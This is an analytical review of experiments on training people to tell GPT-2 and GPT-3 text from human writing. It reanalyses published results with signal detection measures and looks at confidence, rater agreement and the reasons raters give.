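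In the same study, accuracy differed far more between topics than it did with any of the training. People were right about 67% of the time on back pain and 47% on diabetes, whether or not they had experience of the condition. In their comments, they more often described the machine's advice on back pain as formal and generic, and its advice on diabetes as warm and personal. Each figure rests on only three questions, with one human and one machine reply to each, so the gap may reflect those particular replies more than the two conditions. Choosing different texts could therefore change accuracy by several times as much as three explained examples did.

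## Did training sharpen judgment or only make raters readier to say "machine"?

Untrained raters tended to answer "human", so training could have raised their hit rate merely by making them more suspicious. Clark and colleagues found the highest hit rates and F1 scores after training with examples or pairs, but both groups also answered "human" less often. The researchers took this to mean that the raters were willing to consider a broader set of texts machine-generated. That could reflect better judgment, more suspicion or both, and the false-alarm rates can show which.

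### Discernment and bias

Signal detection theory describes any task in which people must tell two kinds of thing apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give examples ranging from detecting faint sounds to judging whether defendants are guilty. Applied to detecting machine-generated text, the theory assumes that each text seems machine-like to the reader to some degree. If the reader has any skill, machine texts seem more machine-like on average, but impressions vary, so some human texts seem more machine-like than some machine texts. The reader answers "machine" whenever the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion.

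A reader who lowers the criterion catches more machine texts but also accuses more human writers. To catch more machine texts and accuse fewer humans, the reader needs a wider gap between the two sets of impressions. The standard measure of that gap is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reader can't tell the texts apart, and a d′ of 1 means that the average impressions are one standard deviation apart. A second formula measures bias:

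c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

Here c is positive for a reader who leans towards "human", negative for one who leans towards "machine" and 0 for one who favours neither.

These measures and plain accuracy can lead to different conclusions. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two people taking a memory test for faces. The first recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and mistakes 16% of the new faces for old ones. The second recognises 98% but also mistakes half of the new faces for old ones. On average the first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet d′ is about 2 for both. The second person's memory is about as good as the first's, but they say "old" more readily.

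Bias affects accuracy much less when raters have as little skill as those who judged GPT-3 texts. A rater with a d′ of 0.34 would get 57% right with no bias and 56% right with a c of 0.4, which is about the strongest lean towards "human" in any untrained group. A change in bias alone therefore can't explain the rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% after training with examples, though it could explain much of the rise in the hit rate.

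### Calculating the false alarms

Clark and colleagues did not publish false-alarm rates, but their other figures imply them. If half the texts are machine-generated, the share of "machine" answers is the average of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Rearranging gives

false-alarm rate = 2 × share of "machine" answers − hit rate.

Untrained raters of stories, for example, answered "machine" 37.85% of the time and had a hit rate of 0.36, so their false-alarm rate was 2 × 0.3785 − 0.36 ≈ 0.40. In the table below, the hit rates come from the paper, and the last three columns are calculated from its figures.

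| Training | Texts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stories | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| None | News | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| None | Recipes | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Instructions | Stories | 0.42 | 0.43 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | News | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Instructions | Recipes | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Examples | Stories | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
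| Examples | News | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Examples | Recipes | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Comparison | Stories | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Comparison | News | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Comparison | Recipes | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The calculated values are approximate. Rounding in the published hit rates can move d′ by about 0.03 either way. The groups also may not have judged equal numbers of human and machine texts. Based on the published precision figures, machine texts seem to have made up 48% to 54% of the total in each group, which would change the false-alarm rates by at most one percentage point.

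The published figures for untrained raters of news are slightly inconsistent. The paper reports their accuracy as 51%, but their precision and hit rate imply about 52.5%. Using the 51% figure gives a false-alarm rate of 0.35 rather than 0.32, and a d′ of 0.05 rather than 0.14.

Sampling error matters more than any of this. Each row is based on about 325 judgments of human texts and 325 of machine texts, so the standard error is about 0.1 for each d′ and about 0.14 for the difference between two rows.

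### Examples mostly sharpened judgment, pairs mostly raised suspicion

On stories, training with examples raised the hit rate from 0.36 to 0.53 and left the false-alarm rate at about 0.40. Trained raters answered "machine" to about eight more stories in every hundred, and nearly all of the extra answers were right. d′ rose from −0.10 to 0.34, an increase of about three standard errors.

Part of that gain may be luck. The untrained raters' d′ was −0.10, which means they called human stories machine-generated slightly more often than they did machine stories. Stanislaw and Todorov list chance as one cause of negative values, and this one is only one standard error below zero. If the untrained raters were just guessing, their true d′ was zero, and the examples improved it by about 0.34 rather than 0.44.

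The value of c for stories also fell, from 0.31 to 0.09, although raters mistook no more human-written stories for machine-generated ones than before. The formula measures the criterion from the midpoint between raters' impressions of human and machine texts. When machine texts start to seem more machine-like, that midpoint moves even if the raters' threshold doesn't. A fall in c, or in the share of "human" answers, therefore doesn't by itself show that raters became more suspicious of all texts.

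Raters judging recipes showed some of both effects after training with examples. Their hit rate rose from 0.34 to 0.51, and their false-alarm rate rose from 0.34 to 0.39, which means they became somewhat readier to label human-written recipes as machine-generated. Because hits rose more than false alarms, sensitivity (d′) increased from almost zero to 0.32.

On news, the hit rate rose from 0.37 to 0.45, and the false-alarm rate rose almost as much, from about 0.32 to 0.39. d′ rose only from 0.14 to 0.15, so training mostly made raters readier to say "machine". With the alternative figure for untrained raters, d′ would have risen by 0.10, still less than one standard error. The three domains may not really differ, since the gains in d′ on stories and news are only about two standard errors apart.

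Comparison training shows why the hit rate is a poor measure of judgment. Averaged over the three domains, the hit rate after this training was 50%, the same as after training with examples and well above the 36% of untrained raters. But the false-alarm rate was 45%, compared with 39% after examples and 35% without training. On recipes, comparison training raised both hits and false alarms by 12 points, leaving d′ at almost zero. Stories were the only domain with a sizeable gain in d′.

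The practice format may have encouraged this suspicion. Each practice pair contained a machine text, so raters may have kept expecting one when they judged single passages. Clark and colleagues did not test this, and the choice of extra practice texts could also have had an effect.

Written instructions changed bias least, with an average hit rate of 39% and a false-alarm rate of 35%. The average gain in d′ was about 0.25 after examples, 0.11 after pairs and 0.09 after instructions. The gain after examples is about three standard errors above zero, while the other two are each little more than one. Examples therefore probably improved discernment, but the evidence that pairs or instructions did is weak.

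The improved scores were still modest. The best result of the three trainings, on stories after training with examples, was almost identical to that of untrained people in the study by Chein and colleagues. Those people correctly identified 53% of AI texts and 61% of human ones (a false-alarm rate of 39%), for an average d′ of 0.40. The texts and participants differed, so we can't infer from this how well the training would have worked in that study.

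### What d′ and c leave open

The formula for d′ separates skill from bias completely only if impressions of human and machine texts both follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal spread is a doubtful assumption and that two-way answers cannot test it. Testing it takes ratings on a scale, where each step acts as a separate criterion. The four answer options used by Clark and colleagues would give three pairs of hit and false-alarm rates per group, but the published table merges these into one pair.

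The table also pools raters who may have called nearly everything human with others who called nearly everything machine-generated, which tends to make d′ look smaller than it is for a typical rater. Calculating d′ separately for each rater would not work well either, because someone who saw only two or three machine texts could easily have a hit rate of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite.

A change in bias also doesn't show how a rater's thinking changed. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* discusses this problem for a game that teaches people to recognise misinformation. Players might judge more posts false because the posts seem less true to them, or because they use the rating scale differently. Similarly, raters who had practised on pairs might have seen signs of a machine in every text, or needed fewer signs before answering "machine". Either change would raise both hits and false alarms.

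Studies of the same game show how easily researchers can mistake suspicion for skill. In Bad News, players learn the techniques of misinformation by spreading it, and early evaluations found that they trusted false headlines less afterwards. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) describe a reanalysis by two of them. It found that in all but two data sets the game made people more sceptical of headlines without helping them tell true from false.

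In one of the exceptions, everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that test with 150 people, half of whom saw the sets in reverse order, and found no significant change in discrimination or bias. The experiment on GPT-3 texts does not have this weakness because trained and untrained raters judged the same texts.

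Training with images gives a more encouraging result. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts on real and AI-generated pictures. Between two rounds of 40 pictures, an expert spent half an hour explaining typical flaws in AI images. The presentation contained 50 AI images and seven real photographs with defects such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-generated. After the training, d′ was 0.36 higher, while c had moved by a non-significant 0.12 towards "AI-generated".

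Kamali and colleagues also report that accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points, but this figure is misleading. Half the analysts saw one set of images first and half saw the other, and the regression term behind the figure measures how much the two sets differed in difficulty. The published results, averaged over both orders, show gains of about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI-generated ones. These gains fit the d′ result and still mean that analysts caught more AI images without rejecting more real ones.

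### Surer, but not much more often right

Raters who trained with examples became much more confident. They chose "definitely human-written" or "definitely machine-generated" for about 65% of texts, compared with 50% for untrained raters, but accuracy rose by only about five points. On news, "definitely" answers rose from 52% to 66%, although d′ hardly changed. The other two types of training had little effect on confidence, with 49% "definitely" answers after instructions and 53% after pairs.

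Practice may have taught raters to choose the more definite answer. For the story about the man in the silence, the screen gave "definitely machine-generated" as the correct answer, so raters could have learned that correct answers are definite. Raters who practised on pairs did not use the four-point scale until the test, and their confidence rose by only three points. This fits the explanation, but the two kinds of training differed in other ways.

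Clark and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for "definitely" and "possibly" answers, so some of the added confidence may have been justified. Overall accuracy, which was about 55% after training with examples, gives a rough idea of how much. If the 35% of answers marked "possibly" were right half the time, as guesses would be, the "definitely" answers were right about 58% of the time. The "definitely" answers could have been more accurate than that only if the "possibly" answers were worse than guesses.

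Agreement between raters stayed low as well. Krippendorff's alpha never exceeded 0.11 after any training, and the groups that agreed more were not more accurate. Agreement was highest among raters who judged stories after reading the instructions, but their d′ was about zero. The instructions may have led them to notice the same features, but if so, those features did not distinguish GPT-3's stories from the human ones.

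Low agreement is partly to be expected when raters have so little skill. If each rater had independently labeled 53% of machine stories and 40% of human ones as machine-written, alpha would be about 0.02. After training with examples, alpha for stories was 0.06, so some stories probably struck several raters the same way, rightly or wrongly, but one rater's answer still barely helped predict another's.

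Treating raters' certainty as evidence would make training with examples seem to have worked much better than it did. A researcher might do this by giving more weight to "definitely" answers, or by taking a large share of them as a sign that raters found the task easy. Chein and colleagues note that people have reported high certainty while scoring near chance on AI-generated prose, poems, faces, videos and artworks.

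Teachers can do more harm when they are wrongly certain, because they may then accuse a student. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* raises this danger and reports that people who received no feedback made most errors when they felt most confident. Feedback after every answer largely removed this problem. Raters in the examples group had no feedback during the test, and Clark and colleagues did not report how many of these raters' false accusations were "definite".

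## Did students learn more from a group walk-through or a scored game?

Clark and colleagues' explained examples took a few minutes and raised accuracy by about five points. Daphne Ippolito, then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, co-led two studies in which university students trained for longer. In one, students went through ten texts as a group before judging GPT-2's writing. In the other, they played a scored game, and one class averaged almost 150 rounds per player. The walk-through students did far better than untrained crowd workers, and one of the two classes that played the game improved with practice. But the studies scored raters too differently to show which method taught more, and in both, something besides the training could explain the gain.

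### Ten examples before the test

Ippolito and colleagues took half of their excerpts from web pages and generated the other half with the second-largest GPT-2 model, using each of three sampling methods for a third of them. A rater first saw 16 word-pieces, about a dozen words, and answered on the four-point scale that Clark and colleagues later adopted. The excerpt then grew to 32, 64, 128 and 192 word-pieces, the last being roughly 150 words, and the rater could change the answer each time. After the last answer, the screen showed whether that answer was right.

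The researchers first gave the task to Mechanical Turk workers, who made 900 judgments and were right about half the time, even on the full excerpts. When the workers answered "definitely", they chose "human" more than 70% of the time. The researchers then turned to university students and led them as a group through ten texts picked by hand to show the range of human and machine writing. Four were written by people, including a news item about computer chips for self-driving cars. The other six came from GPT-2, including an account of a Harry Potter book in which Harry can't walk unless spells cover his feet.

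After that, the students worked without further guidance. They made 475 judgments and were right 71.4% of the time on the full excerpts. Only 52% of their "definitely" answers were "human", so they no longer had the crowd workers' strong bias toward answering "human".

Ippolito and colleagues call these students "expert raters", though their only preparation was ten examples. They report that the best students reached 85% or more, and suggest that people can do very well at this task. The individual scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the six students above 85% judged at most 14 excerpts each, and two of them judged only one or two. Among the ten students who judged at least 26, accuracy ranged from 58% to just under 85%. Luck alone would not usually produce so wide a spread, so some students were probably better than others.

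Pairs of raters agreed on only 59% of excerpts on average. This sounds like confusion, but it is what one should expect from people who are right 71.4% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two such raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.714² + 0.286² ≈ 0.59.

If the students' mistakes really were independent, a researcher could take the majority answer from three students and be right about 80% of the time. That is nearly nine percentage points better than a single student, without any more training.

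### Longer excerpts were easier, and top-k text was hardest

The students became more accurate as they saw more of each text. At 16 word-pieces, their most common answer by far was "possibly human-written", and most of their mistakes were machine texts that they took for human ones. At full length, the two kinds of mistake were about equally common. Students also needed more text to decide that a machine wrote it than to decide that a human did. This makes sense if readers assume a human author until they notice something wrong, because a dozen words leave little room for a contradiction or a drift off topic. For example, the students caught an error in one longer excerpt, where GPT-2 described Atlanta as the information hub of the nation's capital.

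Short texts are hard for software to classify too. On text from two of the three sampling methods, the researchers' own detection program was right about 55% of the time when given only a couple of word-pieces, and about 81% of the time at full length. Very short texts contain few clues, and training raters cannot add more.

The sampling method also made a large difference. On full excerpts, the students were right 64% of the time when the machine text came from top-k sampling, 77% for nucleus sampling and 71% for sampling from all possible words. The human excerpts came from the same set, so the 13-point gap between top-k and nucleus means students correctly identified nucleus texts about 26 percentage points more often than top-k texts. Top-k left GPT-2 only 40 candidates for each word, while nucleus sampling left more than 500 on average, which allowed many more odd word choices. Ippolito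 and colleagues treat nucleus and unrestricted sampling as equally hard for people, which is reasonable with only about 80 judgments of each.

### Was it the walk-through or the students?

The students beat the crowd workers by 21 points. All of the students and none of the crowd workers had a walk-through before the test, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the groups. Both groups learned after each excerpt whether they had been right, so feedback alone can't explain the gap.

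Inattention probably explains some of the gap in accuracy between the students and the crowd workers. One question in ten included a sentence telling raters which answer to choose. Students followed it 91.8% of the time and crowd workers 83%. If raters who missed the instruction guessed between human and machine, they would have given the requested answer half the time by luck, which implies that about a third of the crowd workers' answers were guesses. If the other two thirds had been as accurate as the students' answers, the crowd workers would have scored about 64%, and inattention would account for roughly a third of the gap. It could account for more if some workers looked only for the instruction and skimmed the rest.

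Raters also differ in experience. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users of language models detected machine text well without training or feedback, while people who rarely used them did poorly. ChatGPT did not exist when the students took their test, but the students may have differed from the crowd workers in other ways that help with detection, such as education or comfort with English. Ippolito and colleagues name both as open questions.

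The crowd workers' score looks low. Clark and colleagues, who screened out careless workers, later found that untrained Mechanical Turk workers got 58% on text from the largest GPT-2 model, which should have been harder to detect. Against that 58%, the students' lead shrinks to about 13 points, although the texts also differed. Students may well learn more from going through ten examples with a teacher than from reading three on a screen. To find out how much more, researchers would have to give the walk-through to a random half of the students and test them all.

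### One round of Real or Fake Text

Real or Fake Text began as a student project. Ippolito suggested it to two students, Liam Dugan and Arun Kirubarajan, while co-teaching a course on text generation in 2020, according to Penn Engineering's *In Question*. Ippolito argues that marking yes-or-no answers right or wrong "is not ideal for training users". The game uses the boundary task instead, so players look for the sentence where the machine-generated text begins.

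A player first chooses news, stories, recipes or speeches by US presidents. For stopping *n* sentences after the first machine-generated one, Dugan and colleagues award

max(5 − *n*, 0)

points, and for stopping too early they award none.

For example, a person might write the first five sentences of a recipe and GPT-2 the rest. The first "sentence" is the title and list of ingredients. The player accepts sentences 6 and 7 as human, then reads in sentence 8 that it is time to stir in the cream, which isn't on the list. The player stops there and can select a reason, such as a breach of common sense. The choice is two sentences late, so it earns 5 − 2 = 3 points. Stopping at sentence 6 would have earned 5 points, stopping at sentence 10 would have earned 1, and stopping at sentence 5 would have earned none.

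The screen then shows who wrote each sentence. The player can go back to sentences 6 and 7 and look for clues that were already there. This gives players more to learn from than a test with whole texts, where feedback shows only that an answer was wrong.

### What counts as a good score?

For their 2022 study, Dugan and colleagues recruited students from an artificial intelligence course at Penn. The students completed 42,165 rounds, of which the researchers kept 21,646. The researchers discarded some rounds because players had exploited the scoring, and others so that the switch from human to machine text was spread evenly over the passages. In the remaining rounds, players found the exact point of the switch 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and averaged 2.08 points, compared with 1.31 by chance.

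The chance score of 1.31 follows from the scoring rule. The switch can come at any sentence from the second to the tenth, or not at all, which makes ten possibilities. If the true answer and the player's guess are both random, there are 100 equally likely combinations. Ten are exact hits worth 5 points, nine are one sentence late and worth 4, eight are worth 3, seven are worth 2 and six are worth 1. The average is

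(50 + 36 + 24 + 14 + 6) ÷ 100 = 1.30,

almost exactly the published figure.

But a player can beat random guessing without reading the passage. Someone who always waits for the tenth sentence never stops too early unless the passage has no switch, and averages 1.5 points under the same assumptions. Some students worked this out. Many settled on answering that the whole passage was human, which also spared them from giving a reason. Dugan and colleagues therefore removed every run of five or more identical answers, a total of 3,694 rounds from 61 of the 241 players. This filter would miss a player who switched between several late answers, so 1.5 is a more cautious baseline than 1.31. The players' average of 2.08 is still well above it.

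The top score of 5 points is an unrealistic target. As a check, the researchers included some news passages that switched to a different article instead of to machine text. Players averaged only 2.75 points on these, though the researchers had expected them to be trivial.

In rounds that contained machine text, players picked a machine-generated sentence 72.3% of the time. This percentage measures something different from the 71.4% that students reached after the walk-through, since a player could get 100% by always picking the tenth sentence.

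In *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023) later trained programs to find the switch in the same passages. They report that, after they removed duplicate passages, the best program found the exact switch point 49.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the human players. The program had an advantage because it saw all ten sentences at once, while a player had to decide before seeing the rest. The researchers also show that the 10% chance figure is a little low, because answering "all human" every time would have been exactly right 15.3% of the time in their version of the data.

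### One class improved and the other did not

Dugan and colleagues looked for a learning effect in their 2020 pilot. They paid 200 Mechanical Turk workers to play ten rounds each with news articles, and after every round showed them where the text had switched from human to machine writing. Those who passed an attention check found the exact switch 15.8% of the time, and their scores rose little or not at all over the ten rounds. The workers' pay didn't depend on their answers, and ten rounds may have been too few to learn from.

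The students played much longer, in two groups from different sections of the course. Group A got basic instructions and a fixed reward, two points of extra course credit for half an hour of play. Group B got a detailed guide with a list of typical machine errors, annotated examples and common pitfalls. Its members earned one point of course credit for every 250 points in the game, up to two. At their average score, they needed about 235 rounds for full credit.

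| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Basic | Detailed guide |
| Course credit | Fixed | Tied to score |
| Players | 141 | 102 |
| Rounds kept per player | 46 | 148 |
| Average score | 1.97 | 2.13 |
| Seconds per sentence | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Correlation of score with rounds played | −0.06 | 0.42 |

Group B improved with practice, but Group A did not. In the conference version of the paper, Dugan and colleagues report correlations of −0.05 for Group A and 0.53 for Group B, which lead to the same conclusion.

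Both groups saw the true source of every sentence after each round, so feedback alone was not enough here. This may be because the feedback showed where the machine took over but didn't explain what was wrong with the sentences. Group A had no guide to explain this and no incentive to work it out. Feedback can be enough in other conditions. In the Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues, accuracy was 65.1% with feedback and 55.4% without it.

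The reason for Group B's improvement is less clear. Its members had both the guide and an incentive to try, and no group had only one of the two. Either could have been enough, or the guide may have helped only because the students had an incentive to use it. Group B spent about 14% longer on each sentence, and players generally scored higher when they took longer, so effort may have played a part. The students in the two sections may also have differed from the start. Randomly assigning players to four groups, with the guide, the incentive, both or neither, would separate the two effects.

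The size of the improvement is also unclear. The correlations seem to describe average scores at successive points in play. If so, 0.42 measures how steadily the average rose, not how much. Over all rounds, Group B averaged only 0.17 points more than Group A.

Some of the rise may have had causes other than better judgment. The researchers assigned each player a genre for the first 50 rounds, then let players choose. Players most often chose recipes, where they found machine text easier to spot than in news. A typical member of Group A stopped at about the point where this choice began. Group B also had more reason to learn how the scoring worked, and a player who waits a little longer when unsure will often earn more points without being any better at recognising machine text. The students who reached the later rounds may also have been keener.

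Group A's members may have learned something despite their flat scores, then lost interest. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, which they attribute to fatigue. Group B's incentive may have kept its members attentive well past that point.

A survey after the game gave Dugan and colleagues weak additional evidence for the guide. The answer that best predicted a player's score was whether the player reported having read it, but in their appendix they describe this link as very slight and report no significant correlations in the survey. Students also chose whether to read the guide, and those who did may have played more carefully. Group B was the class that received the detailed guide, so the answer may partly reflect which class a student was in.

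Dugan and colleagues conclude that people can improve at the task with the right incentives, and that they can be trained to do well. The university went further when it announced the work, and said the team had proved that people can be trained to tell the difference. The results show that one well-prepared and motivated class improved its score, but not how much of that improvement came from being taught.

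### The choice of text mattered more than the choice of class

The two classes differed by 0.17 points, which looks small compared with the differences between kinds of text. The table shows average scores from the main study for several versions of GPT-2. The researchers set the limit for nucleus sampling at 40% of the total probability.

| Model and sampling | Stories | News | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
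| Largest GPT-2, always the most likely word | 1.48 | 1.68 | – |
| Largest GPT-2, nucleus sampling | 1.65 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| Largest GPT-2, all words allowed | 2.50 | 2.20 | – |
| Smallest GPT-2, nucleus sampling | 2.26 | – | – |

On stories, players scored 0.6 points more against the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, than against the largest. Model size may matter less among later models. Loth and colleagues compared texts from six models, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, and found no significant difference in how human they seemed.

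Sampling had an even larger effect on stories. Players did best when GPT-2 could pick any word, as expected if unlikely words produce the mistakes people notice. They did worst when it always picked the most likely word. Dou and colleagues had found many errors in GPT-3 text written that way, but Dugan and colleagues penalized repetition throughout, which removes the most obvious fault of such text. Players averaged 1.48 on these stories, no better than they could have done by always waiting for the tenth sentence.

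With the same model and sampling, recipes were easier to judge than news or stories. The ingredient list gives players something to check later steps against, as with the missing cream. Recipes also rely on unwritten knowledge, such as the fact that eggs need cracking before whisking. Dugan and colleagues expected further training on half a million recipes to make GPT-2 more convincing, but players scored slightly higher against this version, averaging 2.18.

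After the main study, Dugan and colleagues ran another round in which about three quarters of the machine text came from GPT-3 and the rest from the largest GPT-2. They found no significant difference between the models in this round. With nucleus sampling, players averaged fewer points on GPT-3's stories than on GPT-2's (1.41 versus 1.61), but more on GPT-3's recipes than on GPT-2's (1.60 versus 1.36).

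The researchers mainly blame the format, but another possible explanation, given the scores, is that players in this round did badly against both models. They scored 1.36 on GPT-2's recipes, which is close to random guessing, whereas players in the main study averaged 2.00 on recipes from the same model at the same settings. If players can barely detect GPT-2, a better model can't lower their scores much further. The round therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 was as easy to detect as GPT-2, or that skills learned on one model carry over to the other.

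### Coloured words as an aid

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) describes a program that colours each word in a text by its rank among a small language model's predictions for that position. The ten most likely words are green, the rest of the top 100 are yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 are red and all others are purple. Human writing shows more red and purple because people choose surprising words more often than a model with restricted sampling does. In the paper's samples, words outside the top 100 were 2.4 times as common in human text as in generated text.

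Thirty-five students in a university class on language processing tried the program. Each judged five texts without the program's colours, then five with them, and had 90 seconds per text. In each round, two texts came from the *New York Times*, two from GPT-2 and one from software that the *Washington Post* used for routine reports. Accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colours to 72.3% with them. A student who called every text fake would have been right 60% of the time, more often than these students were without the colours.

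The starting figure of 54.2% is also doubtful. Gehrmann and colleagues report how often students trusted the texts overall, and how often they trusted those from each of the two programs. These rates imply an accuracy of about 47% without colours. If the lower figure is right, the gain was larger than reported.

However, the students always saw the coloured texts second, after a short tutorial and practice on five texts, so the improvement may not be due only to the colours. The researchers hoped the program would also teach people what to look for, but they did not test the students again without the colours, so it is not known whether any of the benefit would have lasted.

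GLTR's colours also depend on how models choose words. Ippolito and colleagues doubted that the colours would stay useful once models produced good text without the statistical traces that GLTR displays. A small later test in *ExaGPT* (Koike, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to that doubt. Four people saw evidence based on GLTR for human texts and for texts by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and an open model called Dolly. They judged whether a detection program had classified each text correctly, which it had in half the cases. They were right on 57.3% of 96 texts, a result that guessing could have produced.

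## Did training turn attention to content or to surface form?

Training with examples turned raters' attention towards content. Clark and colleagues studied a sample of the comments in which raters explained their answers. After this training, half of the reasons concerned content, compared with a quarter without it, and reasons about form, such as grammar and style, became less common. Accuracy rose by only about five points, so the new reasons did not help raters very much.

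### How the researchers sorted the comments

Clark and colleagues took 150 comments from untrained raters of GPT-3 texts and 150 from raters who had trained with examples. For each kind of text, they picked 50 raters at random from each group and used one comment per rater. Two team members labelled every comment. They had developed the labels using comments from their pilot, working through some together and others separately, and then revised the list.

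| Category | Labels | Untrained | After examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Grammar, spelling and punctuation; level of detail; genre and style; repetition | 47.1% | 32.5% |
| Content | Factual accuracy; consistency; common sense; coherence | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| Machine capabilities | Writer's intent and powers of expression | 28.3% | 17.5% |

The third category covers remarks about what machines can or cannot do, such as the belief that robots know nothing about love. These remarks became less common, although the training did not specifically address them. The researchers left out comments that were too vague to count as reasons.

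The percentages are shares of labels, not of comments, because one comment could receive several labels. Form's share can therefore fall even if nobody stops mentioning form. Suppose 100 raters give one reason each, and 47 of the reasons concern form. If the same 47 appear after training but other raters add 45 about content, form's share drops to about 32%. Comparing the two categories with each other is safer. Content reasons were about half as common as form reasons without training and about one and a half times as common after it.

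The paper does not give the total number of labels, but its other figures imply a minimum. Among the untrained raters, 45 comments mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation and 24 mentioned style or tone. That makes at least 69 form labels, so the total must have been at least 146. If each group had 150 labels, the rise in content would be nearly five standard errors, the fall in form about two and a half, and the fall in remarks about machines a little over two. The rise in content is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two falls are less certain. Clark and colleagues do not report how often the two coders agreed, or whether the coders knew which group a comment came from.

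The team also did not code any comments from raters who trained with instructions or pairs. The pairs group would have been a useful comparison because it read almost the same explanations as the examples group but gained less discernment. If its comments had shifted towards content as much as the examples group's did, that shift would seem less likely to have caused the better judgment.

### Did raters read differently, or only explain themselves differently?

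Raters in the examples group read three model explanations just before writing their own. In the one about the man in the silence, the two faults given were repetition, which is a matter of form, and a lack of direction, which is a matter of content. Some raters may have learned to describe texts this way without reading them any differently.

The training could also have changed which question raters answered, since only those who chose "definitely human-written" had to say why. The published figures make this explanation unlikely. If raters were as ready to say "definitely" when they judged a text human-written as when they judged it machine-generated, about 32% of answers from untrained raters and 36% from trained raters led to that question.

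People often don't know why they reached a judgment. Jakesch and colleagues warn that self-reports can mislead, and used participants' explanations only as a source of features to test against their actual choices. Some comments are not sincere. In the 2020 pilot of the Real or Fake Text game, Dugan and colleagues collected around 3,000 annotations but only a little over 1,200 different comments, because many workers pasted the same one repeatedly. Other comments merely repeat the verdict, such as those quoted in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, a 2026 study of how people identify AI writing in practice, that call a text "soulless" or "AI-y".

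Participants' choices avoid this problem. In the Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues, participants found the human text easier to read only about 30% of the time, yet they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. The odds of a right answer were higher when the human text seemed easier to read than when the machine text did, by a factor of 7.9 without feedback and 3.4 with it. Participants who were told the right answers apparently came to rely less on readability, and the difference between the groups is about 2.4 standard errors.

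Milička and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about style, but the evidence is weaker. Participants without feedback did better when the machine text was more static, formal and cohesive than the human one, as if they expected machines to write stiffly. These effects were not significant in the feedback group, but the estimate for formality was only slightly smaller (−0.28, compared with −0.33 without feedback). The largest gap between the two groups' estimates, for static writing, was only about 1.6 standard errors. The readability result is better evidence that feedback weakened a habit of judging by surface form, though the experiment did not measure whether participants paid more attention to content instead.

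The design of one study of English teachers doesn't let us tell whether training shifted their attention the opposite way, towards form. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ArguGPT*, asked 43 English instructors in China to judge ten essays, half by language learners and half by models from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. The instructors then saw the answers, wrote down what they had noticed about the machine essays and judged ten more. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.7%, but practice may account for some of the gain, because no comparison group did the second round without seeing the answers.

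The instructors listed features of both form and content: faultless grammar and complex sentences, but also opinions without detail and a lack of personal experience. Liu and colleagues did not count these reasons before and after the answers appeared, so the lists do not show whether the instructors' attention shifted. None of these three studies shows that trained raters began paying more attention to form.

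### Form reasons can be good and content reasons bad

The form and content categories don't separate bad reasons from good ones. Repetition counts as form, even when what recurs is an idea rather than a phrase. The instructions training recommended repetition as a sign of machine text but warned raters about grammar and style, which are also form. A rater who followed this advice perfectly could swap grammar for repetition and leave the share of form reasons unchanged.

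In the small pilot with crowd workers and graduate students, the most accurate raters mentioned repetition but rarely style, which suggests that it matters which form cues raters use. But the students, who mentioned repetition more than the crowd workers did, worked on language processing and probably knew how models tend to fail. That knowledge could explain both their choice of cues and any advantage in accuracy. Clark and colleagues give no figures for the pilot.

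The main experiment can't test the idea either, because the researchers published separate counts for grammar and style only for untrained raters. If the examples led raters to cite repetition instead of grammar, the fall in form-based reasons from 47.1% to 32.5% understates how much their reasons improved. But if raters mostly stopped mentioning repetition, the fall isn't an improvement.

Reasons based on content also vary in quality. One comment that Clark and colleagues use to illustrate the label for factual accuracy came from a rater who thought an article seemed machine-generated because it listed many facts. This is a poor reason, because human reporters list facts too.

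Raters can favour content and still do little better than chance, as participants did in a study by Jakesch and colleagues. In a coded sample of the participants' explanations, 40% concerned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone. The most common content reason, given in 14% of all explanations, was that specific detail suggested a human author. Another 6% cited family or life history, but GPT-3 could produce both. Only 2% of explanations mentioned repetition as a sign of AI, although it raised the odds of AI authorship more than any other feature in the analysis.

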